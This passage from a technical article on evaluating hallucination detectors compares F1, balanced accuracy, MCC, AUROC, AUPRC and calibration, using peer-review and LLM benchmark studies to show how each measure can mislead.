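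A ratio of 83 is not absurd, but it is high enough that a conference without a detector should check every review. Doing so would mean 1,141 needless checks, while checking none would mean 20 misses, so checking them all is better if c is above 57. Anyone who should prefer Qwen3-32B to Claude would therefore check every review if they had no detector, and Qwen3-32B saves them 889 checks. A conference that does not consider checking every review worthwhile should choose Claude.

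The 83 checks would take roughly 40 to 60 hours, based on the time reported in *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 15 graduate students looked for mistaken criticisms in reviews of 40 ICLR papers. Three students assessed each paper, and together they spent 244 hours, or about two hours per student per paper. With three or four reviews per paper, that is 30 to 40 minutes per review. This is probably too high for a quick check of one flagged statement, because the students also had to rate the premises behind each criticism.

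The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows the flag. A private question to the reviewer does little harm, but an accusation is more serious, especially at ICLR, whose 2026 guidelines treat false claims in reviews as a violation of its code of ethics, according to *Sem-Detect* (2026). False alarms can also make people less careful, and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that "alarm fatigue" may lead staff to ignore real cases. If the people checking Qwen3-32B's 272 flags overlooked three of the 20 hallucinations, it would lose its advantage in recall over Claude.

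Lin and colleagues suggest using Qwen3-32B as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. If Claude did the second step, it would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. But if it gave the same verdicts as before, it would still miss the same three hallucinations, so the pair would find 17, no more than Claude alone. Keeping the extra recall would require a second check that is better than Claude's first reading.

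Other measures let the user set the cost ratio, including a score proposed in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024). Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives a version that counts true negatives and subtracts a penalty of (1 − t)/t for each miss, where t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. For the reviews, a ratio of 83 corresponds to checking any review with at least a 1.2 percent chance of containing a hallucination. The two detectors tie again at that ratio. Qwen3-32B scores 889, with 889 true negatives and no misses, and Claude, with 1,138 true negatives and three misses, scores 1,138 − 3 × 83 = 889.

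### How certain is a recall of 20 out of 20?

The detector found all 20 hallucinations but could still miss others. A detector with a true recall of r finds 20 out of 20 with probability r²⁰. That probability is 2.5 percent when r is 83 percent, which makes 83 percent the lower end of the standard exact 95 percent confidence interval for recall. At a prevalence of 1.7 percent, the 13,803 NeurIPS reviews that Lin and colleagues examined in a separate study would contain about 240 with hallucinations. A detector with 83 percent recall would miss about 40 of those.

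The usual textbook interval, which is based on the normal distribution, fails here because its width depends on the variation in the sample. With 20 successes out of 20 there is none, so the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead, and both have a lower end of about 84 percent here. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, has the same problem as the textbook interval, because every resample is also 20 out of 20. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, in simulations with 15 yes-or-no results, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 96 percent of the time with Wilson's method and only 69 percent with the bootstrap.

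Claude found 17 of the 20 hallucinations. The Wilson interval for its recall is 64 to 95 percent, which overlaps with Qwen3-32B's. A paired comparison is also inconclusive, because the detectors disagreed on only three hallucinations, all of which Qwen3-32B found. If each detector were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, there would be a 25 percent chance that one of them would be right all three times.

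The difference in false alarms, 252 against 3, is far too large to be due to chance, so the break-even ratio of 83 is uncertain mainly because it depends on just three misses. If Claude had missed only one hallucination, the ratio would have been 249, and if it had missed six, about 42.

### Hallucinations that nobody annotated

These intervals assume that the 20 hallucinations are a fair sample of all those in the reviews. The two experts compared the reviews with the papers without seeing any detector's output, so the detectors could not influence the labels. But Lin and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed, and if the experts overlooked a hallucination, a detector that fails to flag it is not counted as missing it.

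Several studies suggest that reviewers make mistakes much more often. Ryu and colleagues' annotators judged 15.2 percent of the criticisms in ICLR reviews to be wrong or based on a false premise, although agreement between annotators was only moderate. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check concrete criticisms in NeurIPS 2021 reviews against the final versions of the papers, which clearly refuted 18.2 percent of them. Some of these criticisms may have been correct until the authors revised their papers.

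*Sem-Detect* uses a definition closer to Lin and colleagues', because it excludes errors that could come from misunderstanding the paper. Its language-model judge, instructed to be extremely conservative, still found 0.32 hallucinated claims per human review for 30 ICLR papers. If such claims were spread independently across reviews, about 27 percent of the 1,161 reviews, or 318, would contain at least one. Recall could then be at most 0.86 for Qwen3-32B, which flagged 272 reviews, and 0.06 for Claude, which flagged 20.

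Lin and colleagues' other study gives reason to doubt a rate this high, at least by their experts' standards. Experts inspected 200 cases that the fine-tuned detector had flagged among the 13,803 reviews and confirmed only 11, or 5.5 percent, close to the 7.4 percent precision in the main test. If each case was a whole review and hallucinations were as common as in *Sem-Detect*, even random flags would have been right about 27 percent of the time. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each group counts as a hallucination.

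Annotators quite likely overlooked a smaller number of hallucinations, because people miss errors in easier texts too. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the number of known errors rose 31 percent, from 1,627 to 2,131, after annotators reviewed extra candidates suggested by a language model. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues re-examined news summaries for which two language models agreed with each other but not with the benchmark's human label. Human adjudicators agreed with the models in 71 percent of these cases on one dataset and 87 percent on the other, though they could read the models' reasons, which may have swayed them.

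An increase of 31 percent would mean about six more hallucinated reviews. If Qwen3-32B had flagged all six, its recall would stay at 1 and its precision would rise to 9.6 percent. If it had flagged none of them, its recall would fall to 20 out of 26, or 77 percent. Overlooked errors are probably subtle and may also be harder for detectors to catch, so the recalls in the table are more likely too high than too low.

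Any hallucinations the detector missed are among the 889 reviews it cleared, so rechecking the flagged reviews cannot settle its recall. Even if experts carefully reread 200 of the cleared reviews and found no hallucinations, as many as 11 of the other 689 could still contain them, at the 95 percent confidence level. Recall could then be as low as 20 out of 31, or 65 percent.

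## AI judges scored separately on ranking, decisions and flag rate

F1 was not enough to choose between Qwen3-32B and Claude on peer reviews, because it combines misses and false alarms in one number. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for how well a detector ranks answers, how good its verdicts are, how many answers it flags and whether its probabilities are accurate.

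Their October 2026 study tests five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each without writing any text. The five are jev (TypeSafe AI), d1 (Liquid AI), clef (Cloudflare), pplx (Perplexity) and gpt-6-luna (OpenAI). For comparison, the researchers asked gpt-6-sol, an OpenAI model that generates text, for a verdict and its own probability estimates. Judging all 9,852 test items cost $0.21 with pplx and $30.80 with gpt-6-sol. Every judge flags an item when it puts the probability of a hallucination above a preset threshold of 0.5.

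The items come from six datasets and cover false facts, invented facts, conflicts with a source, self-contradictions and broken instructions. Liu and colleagues took the labels from each dataset's existing annotations. Their definition of hallucination is broad enough to include a reply that contains spaces when the user had asked for none.

### The measures

Liu and colleagues use AUROC for ranking. For verdicts, flag rate and probabilities they define:

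- Balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2. Flagging everything, nothing or a random selection gives 0.5 on average.
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). This is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels, with each written as 0 or 1. Perfect verdicts score 1 and uninformative ones about 0.
- Excess flag rate = the share of items flagged minus the prevalence, which equals (FP − FN) / n for n items.
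- Expected calibration error. A verdict's confidence is the probability the judge gave it. The researchers sort verdicts into ten equal-width bands of confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts.

Their results tables give balanced accuracy, error rates and macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores), but not MCC, the excess flag rate or the F1 for hallucinations alone. The next two tables add these missing measures, calculated from whole-number counts that reproduce the published balanced accuracy and macro-F1 to the last digit.

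### Two judges that swap places

The instruction dataset has 2,294 replies, of which 1,600 (70 percent) break at least one instruction.

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Excess flag rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 694 | 0 | 0.822 | 0.500 | 0 | +30.3 |
| gpt-6-luna | 617 | 44 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.17 | +25.0 |
| clef | 340 | 352 | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.29 | −0.5 |
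| jev | 390 | 325 | 0.781 | 0.617 | 0.24 | +2.8 |
| d1 | 337 | 423 | 0.756 | 0.625 | 0.24 | −3.7 |
| pplx | 116 | 658 | 0.709 | 0.711 | 0.39 | −23.6 |
| gpt-6-sol | 193 | 231 | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.57 | −1.7 |

(MCC is undefined for a judge that flags everything, and programs usually print 0.)

Among the decision models, gpt-6-luna ranks first on F1 but last on balanced accuracy and MCC, while pplx ranks last on F1 and first on the other two. gpt-6-luna flagged 95 percent of the replies, and its F1 is just 0.003 above the all-positive baseline, neither of which a reader could tell from its F1 alone.

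Whether pplx is a better choice than gpt-6-luna depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. It makes 774 errors, more than gpt-6-luna's 661 and more than the 694 from flagging everything. Compared with gpt-6-luna, it raises 501 fewer false alarms but misses 614 more broken instructions, so it is better only if a false alarm is at least 1.2 times as bad as a miss. Pplx does better on balanced accuracy because that measure gives the two classes equal weight whatever their size. With 1,600 bad replies and 694 good ones, each false alarm counts 2.3 times as much as a miss. F1 gives misses more weight instead, about 1.4 times as much as false alarms at gpt-6-luna's F1, by the half-F1 rule.

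### Similar F1, opposite errors

For conflicts with a source, Liu and colleagues used 2,675 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. Of the answers they used, 943 were hallucinated, which equals the sum of the 160, 579 and 204 hallucinated answers inferred earlier from the recalls that Niu and colleagues published.

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Excess flag rate (points) |
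|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 1,732 | 0 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0 | +64.7 |
| pplx | 55 | 297 | 0.786 | 0.827 | 0.71 | −9.0 |
| jev | 249 | 194 | 0.772 | 0.825 | 0.64 | +2.1 |
| gpt-6-sol | 498 | 56 | 0.762 | 0.827 | 0.62 | +16.5 |
| d1 | 126 | 387 | 0.684 | 0.758 | 0.57 | −9.8 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1,209 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.33 | +44.4 |
| clef | 58 | 568 | 0.545 | 0.682 | 0.47 | −19.1 |

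The F1 scores of pplx and gpt-6-sol differ by only 0.024, and their balanced accuracies are the same to three decimals. But gpt-6-sol raises nine times as many false alarms and misses about a fifth as many hallucinations, so it is the better judge if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Of the four summary measures, only the excess flag rate shows whether a judge flags too much or too little. It does not measure the judge's quality, though. On the instruction dataset, clef's excess flag rate is almost zero because its 340 false alarms and 352 misses nearly cancel out.

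Even this fuller table doesn't show that pplx performs much worse on answers from GPT models. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 on answers written by Llama-2 and Mistral models but only 0.54 on those written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for which gpt-6-sol scores 0.80. One likely reason is that pplx often misses isolated errors. It flagged 57 percent of the answers with one marked passage and 96 percent of those with three or more. A company whose chatbot rarely makes more than one mistake per answer may therefore find pplx much less useful than its overall score suggests.

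### Ranking and calibration

Verdicts at a single threshold reveal little about ranking. For a given recall and false positive rate, the AUROC can be anywhere between

recall × (1 − FPR) and 1 − FPR × (1 − recall)

On RAGTruth, this gives a range of 0.66 to 0.99 for pplx and 0.30 to 0.99 for gpt-6-luna. As with HHEM on the legal chatbot, gpt-6-luna's poor verdicts could come from its ranking or its threshold. Liu and colleagues define AUROC but do not include it in their tables.

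For the decision models, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one averages 0.67 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Low confidence is therefore a moderately useful reason to ask for a second opinion.

The average calibration error is 0.083 to 0.136 for jev, pplx, clef and d1, 0.157 for gpt-6-sol and 0.187 for gpt-6-luna. The model gpt-6-sol gives 88 percent of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts include 69 percent of its errors. A user who wanted to set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is could not treat gpt-6-sol's probabilities as accurate.

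A low calibration error doesn't show that a judge can detect hallucinations either. A judge that gave every RAGTruth answer a 35 percent probability of being hallucinated would never flag anything. Its confidence would always be 65 percent, and it would be right 65 percent of the time. Its calibration error would therefore be almost zero, but its recall would be 0 and its AUROC 0.5.

Liu and colleagues also used confidence to combine judges. In their best arrangement for RAGTruth, pplx passes the fifth of answers on which its confidence is lowest to jev. This raises balanced accuracy from 0.827 to 0.846, which is 1.9 points above gpt-6-sol, for little more than 1 percent of gpt-6-sol's cost. They chose the share to pass on using the same answers they scored, much as one chooses a best-F1 threshold. When they chose it on separate data, the lead over gpt-6-sol shrank to 1.6 points and was no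 longer statistically significant, although the gain over pplx alone remained.

### Powers's objections to F1

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that there is always a better measure than F1. The three objections most relevant here are that F1 ignores true negatives, that it depends on prevalence, and that a system can raise its score by changing how much it flags.

Powers's main example is software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90 percent of the time and a verb otherwise, so a program that always answers "noun" gets an F1 of 0.95 for nouns. Powers reports that developers commonly raised their F1 by replacing statistical methods with this kind of guess.

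Powers recommends MCC or informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Informedness equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so informedness and balanced accuracy rank detectors in the same order. A system that always answers "noun" has an informedness of zero.

The objection about true negatives is convincing for "water", where verbs matter as much as nouns, and for gpt-6-luna, which cleared only 77 of the 694 good replies. But if a measure counts true negatives, researchers could improve their score by padding the test set with correct answers that are easy to recognise. In the example of ten answers, the threshold of 0.75 has a balanced accuracy of 0.79 and an MCC of 0.58. Adding 90 easy correct answers raises these to 0.87 and 0.74, although the detector does no better on the original ten. F1 stays at 0.75 because it ignores true negatives.

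The objection about prevalence also applies to MCC. The imaginary detector used for HalluScan, with a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of one in six, shows this:

| Prevalence | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 74% | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 2.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

Balanced accuracy stays constant however common the positive cases are, but only because it ignores precision, the share of flags that are correct. On the peer reviews, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B has a balanced accuracy of 0.89, although 93 percent of its flags are false alarms. Its low MCC (0.24) and F1 (0.14) partly reflect this.

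Powers points out that much of the disagreement between measures disappears when a detector flags exactly as many items as are positive. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and informedness equals MCC. Claude flagged 20 peer reviews, the same as the number with known hallucinations, and all five measures come to 0.85. Powers treats this match as the natural target. It is a sensible default when it is unclear how the harm of a miss compares with that of a needless check. But a conference that considered a miss 100 times as bad should flag far more than 1.7 percent of its reviews, so an excess flag rate above zero may be deliberate.

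### What F* adds

Hand and colleagues proposed converting F1 to F1 / (2 − F1), which they call F*, to make it easier to interpret. F* always ranks detectors in the same order as F1, so it resolves none of Powers's three objections. On the instruction dataset, gpt-6-luna still scores higher than pplx, 0.70 to 0.55.

F* makes the all-positive baseline easier to use, because a detector that flags everything has an F* equal to the prevalence. For gpt-6-luna, F* is 0.702 and the prevalence is 0.697. Hand and colleagues also mention F1 / (2(1 − F1)), which is the number of correct flags per error. This is 2.4 for gpt-6-luna, 2.3 for flagging everything and 1.2 for pplx.

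Powers also complains that 1 − F1 is not a proper distance. Suppose one detector flags only answer A, another flags only answer B, and a third flags both. The first two are at a distance of 1 from each other, but each is only 1/3 from the third. The route through the third detector therefore totals 2/3, which is shorter than the direct distance, and a proper distance doesn't allow this. Using 1 − F* avoids the problem, which matters for grouping similar detectors but not for choosing one.

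### SHAM-Bench's defence of F1

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) defend F1 for detectors that mark the hallucinated words in a text. Their October benchmark combines 6,461 texts from six human-annotated datasets. About 11 percent of the words are hallucinated, but the share ranges from 3 percent in RAGTruth's summaries to 47 percent in an older set of news summaries.

They argue that supported words, the large majority, would dominate accuracy but do not dominate F1. They also consider balanced accuracy less suitable, because half of it depends on supported words. The arithmetic supports this. If 3 percent of words are hallucinated, a detector that marks 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the other words has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Only one in five of the words it marks is hallucinated, and its F1 of 0.32 reflects this much better.

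Huang and Lane also point out that several of their detectors mark passages without scoring them, which rules out AUROC. But MCC can be computed without scores, and it would be 0.37 in the example just given. Their defence therefore gives reasons to reject AUROC and balanced accuracy, but not MCC.

Marking too many words can raise a detector's F1 where hallucinated words are common. On biographies, where 23 percent of words are hallucinated, a detector called PsiloQA has a recall of 0.99, a precision of 0.24 and an F1 of 0.36, so it must have marked nearly every word. Huang and Lane note that PsiloQA does best on the datasets with the most hallucinations because it marks too much everywhere.

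The way they average F1 can also give a high score to a detector that never marks anything. They report average F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.67 on texts with no hallucinations, where an ordinary F1 could never be above zero. This implies that they calculate F1 for each text separately and give a score of 1 when a detector correctly marks nothing. Since about 82 percent of the RAGTruth answers to questions have no hallucinations, a detector that never marked anything would score about 0.82 on them and, by the same reasoning, 0.77 on RAGTruth's summaries.

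| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Marking nothing (calculated) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.835 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.833 | 0.695 |
| FAVA | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.053 |

On questions, only two of the five detectors score higher than a detector that marks nothing, and on summaries only one does. F1 is meant to exclude the majority class, but averaging it over texts lets that class affect the score again. Counting words across all the texts before calculating F1 would give a detector that marks nothing a score of zero.

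### Area under the precision-recall curve

Some researchers avoid choosing a single threshold by plotting precision against recall at every threshold and reporting the area under the curve. This measure, often called AUPRC, emphasizes the flags a user would see more than AUROC does. Random scores have an AUPRC close to the prevalence of hallucinations, because their precision is close to that prevalence at every recall. An AUPRC of 0.75 is therefore no better than chance if 75 percent of answers are hallucinated.

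*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, June 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The study tested nine detectors on five vision-language models' answers to 4,392 questions about images of the digestive tract. A separate model compared each answer with an expert's and labelled it hallucinated if it contained any clinical error.

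| Detector and model tested | Hallucination rate | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag on MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 0.370 | 0.731 |
| MaxEnt on Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 0.747 | 0.620 |

RadFlag measures how well repeated answers support the original one. On MedGemma-4B it tends to rank correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones, yet its AUPRC is higher than that of MaxEnt, a much better detector based on token probabilities. Even a ranking that put every correct answer ahead of every hallucinated one would have an AUPRC of about 0.56 at RadFlag's prevalence, by the formula

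lowest AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π

Lawal and colleagues report the hallucination rates and use AUROC as their main measure, so a careful reader can avoid the mistake. AUPRC also shares AUROC's main limitation, since neither can be used to choose a threshold or to measure how the detector performs there.

### Recall under a limit on false alarms

Reporting recall within a fixed limit on false alarms describes a threshold that someone might use. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to this. Its system uses a vision-language model's attention weights to predict, as the model describes an image, whether it is about to name an object that is not there. If so, the system switches on a correction called contrastive decoding. False alarms do harm because the correction can spoil text that was fine.

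Hu and colleagues wanted high recall with a controlled false positive rate, and they compared versions that use attention from different layers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the version that uses all 36 layers has a recall of 0.86 at a false positive rate of 13 percent, while a version that uses only the last 12 has a recall of 0.77 at 11 percent. They chose the full version but did not specify a limit on the false positive rate. At the reported thresholds, a limit of 15 percent would support that choice, but a limit of 12 percent would rule it out. For InternVL3.5-8B, a limit of 15 percent would exclude every version, because the lowest false positive rate is 19 percent.

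The reason for a limit on false alarms has to come from outside the test. If a company has 9,500 correct answers a day and enough staff to check 190 false alarms, its limit is 2 percent. Stating how bad each kind of error is, as with the peer reviews, can also justify a limit. The limit should also apply to the system as people will use it. When Hu and colleagues ran the whole system on 100 new images, the correction was active for about 70 percent of the steps in writing the descriptions, which nobody could have predicted from the false positive rate of 13 percent.

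### Wrong labels and shortcuts

All these measures compare a detector's output with labels, so none can correct for wrong labels. Many researchers label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and count an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on answers that two small models gave to questions from three datasets.

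The researchers also had three people assess 200 answers, including many chosen because ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed on them. People agreed with about 40 percent of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. Each method found 96 percent of the answers that people considered wrong. These figures exaggerate the error rates on ordinary answers, because the researchers picked difficult cases.

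Changing the labels greatly changed how good some detectors looked. On one dataset, perplexity looked strong at detecting hallucinations in Mistral's answers with ROUGE labels (AUROC 0.852) but weak with GPT-4o-mini's labels (0.584). Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9 percent, but they divide by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31 percent.

Much of the problem comes from length. A long answer shares a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference, and answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, correct or not. Any detector that responds to length therefore looks better with ROUGE labels. Eigenscore, which is based on a model's internal states, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing any facts, an AUROC rose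 from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length remained a useful cue even with GPT-4o-mini's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of several answers to the same question had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to Eigenscore's 0.75 and 0.69. This helps a user only as long as wrong answers stay longer. Limiting a chatbot to one-sentence replies would remove most of the signal.

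Human labels contain errors too. In SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 to classify these misses, and it attributed 64 percent to mistakes in the human labels. Removing those labels would raise the share of passages found from 75 to 89 percent. The 89 percent is probably too high, because nobody checked the labels on the passages GPT-5-mini found, and GPT-5.4 may have misclassified some of the misses.

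Even a correctly labeled benchmark is a poor test if it gives the answer away. *PARALLAX* compares 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. On HaluEval, one of these four, the study's text-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.98, and DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, had 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

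Some high scores were not due to the prompt. On HaluBench, where models answered freely, DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, both had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.77 for the text-only baseline. But on RAGTruth, all but two methods had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.57.

HALT-RAG's F1 of 0.979 on questions also came from HaluEval. Its detector's inputs include length and word overlap, so differences in wording may account for part of that score. Running a text-only baseline on the same examples would help show how much.
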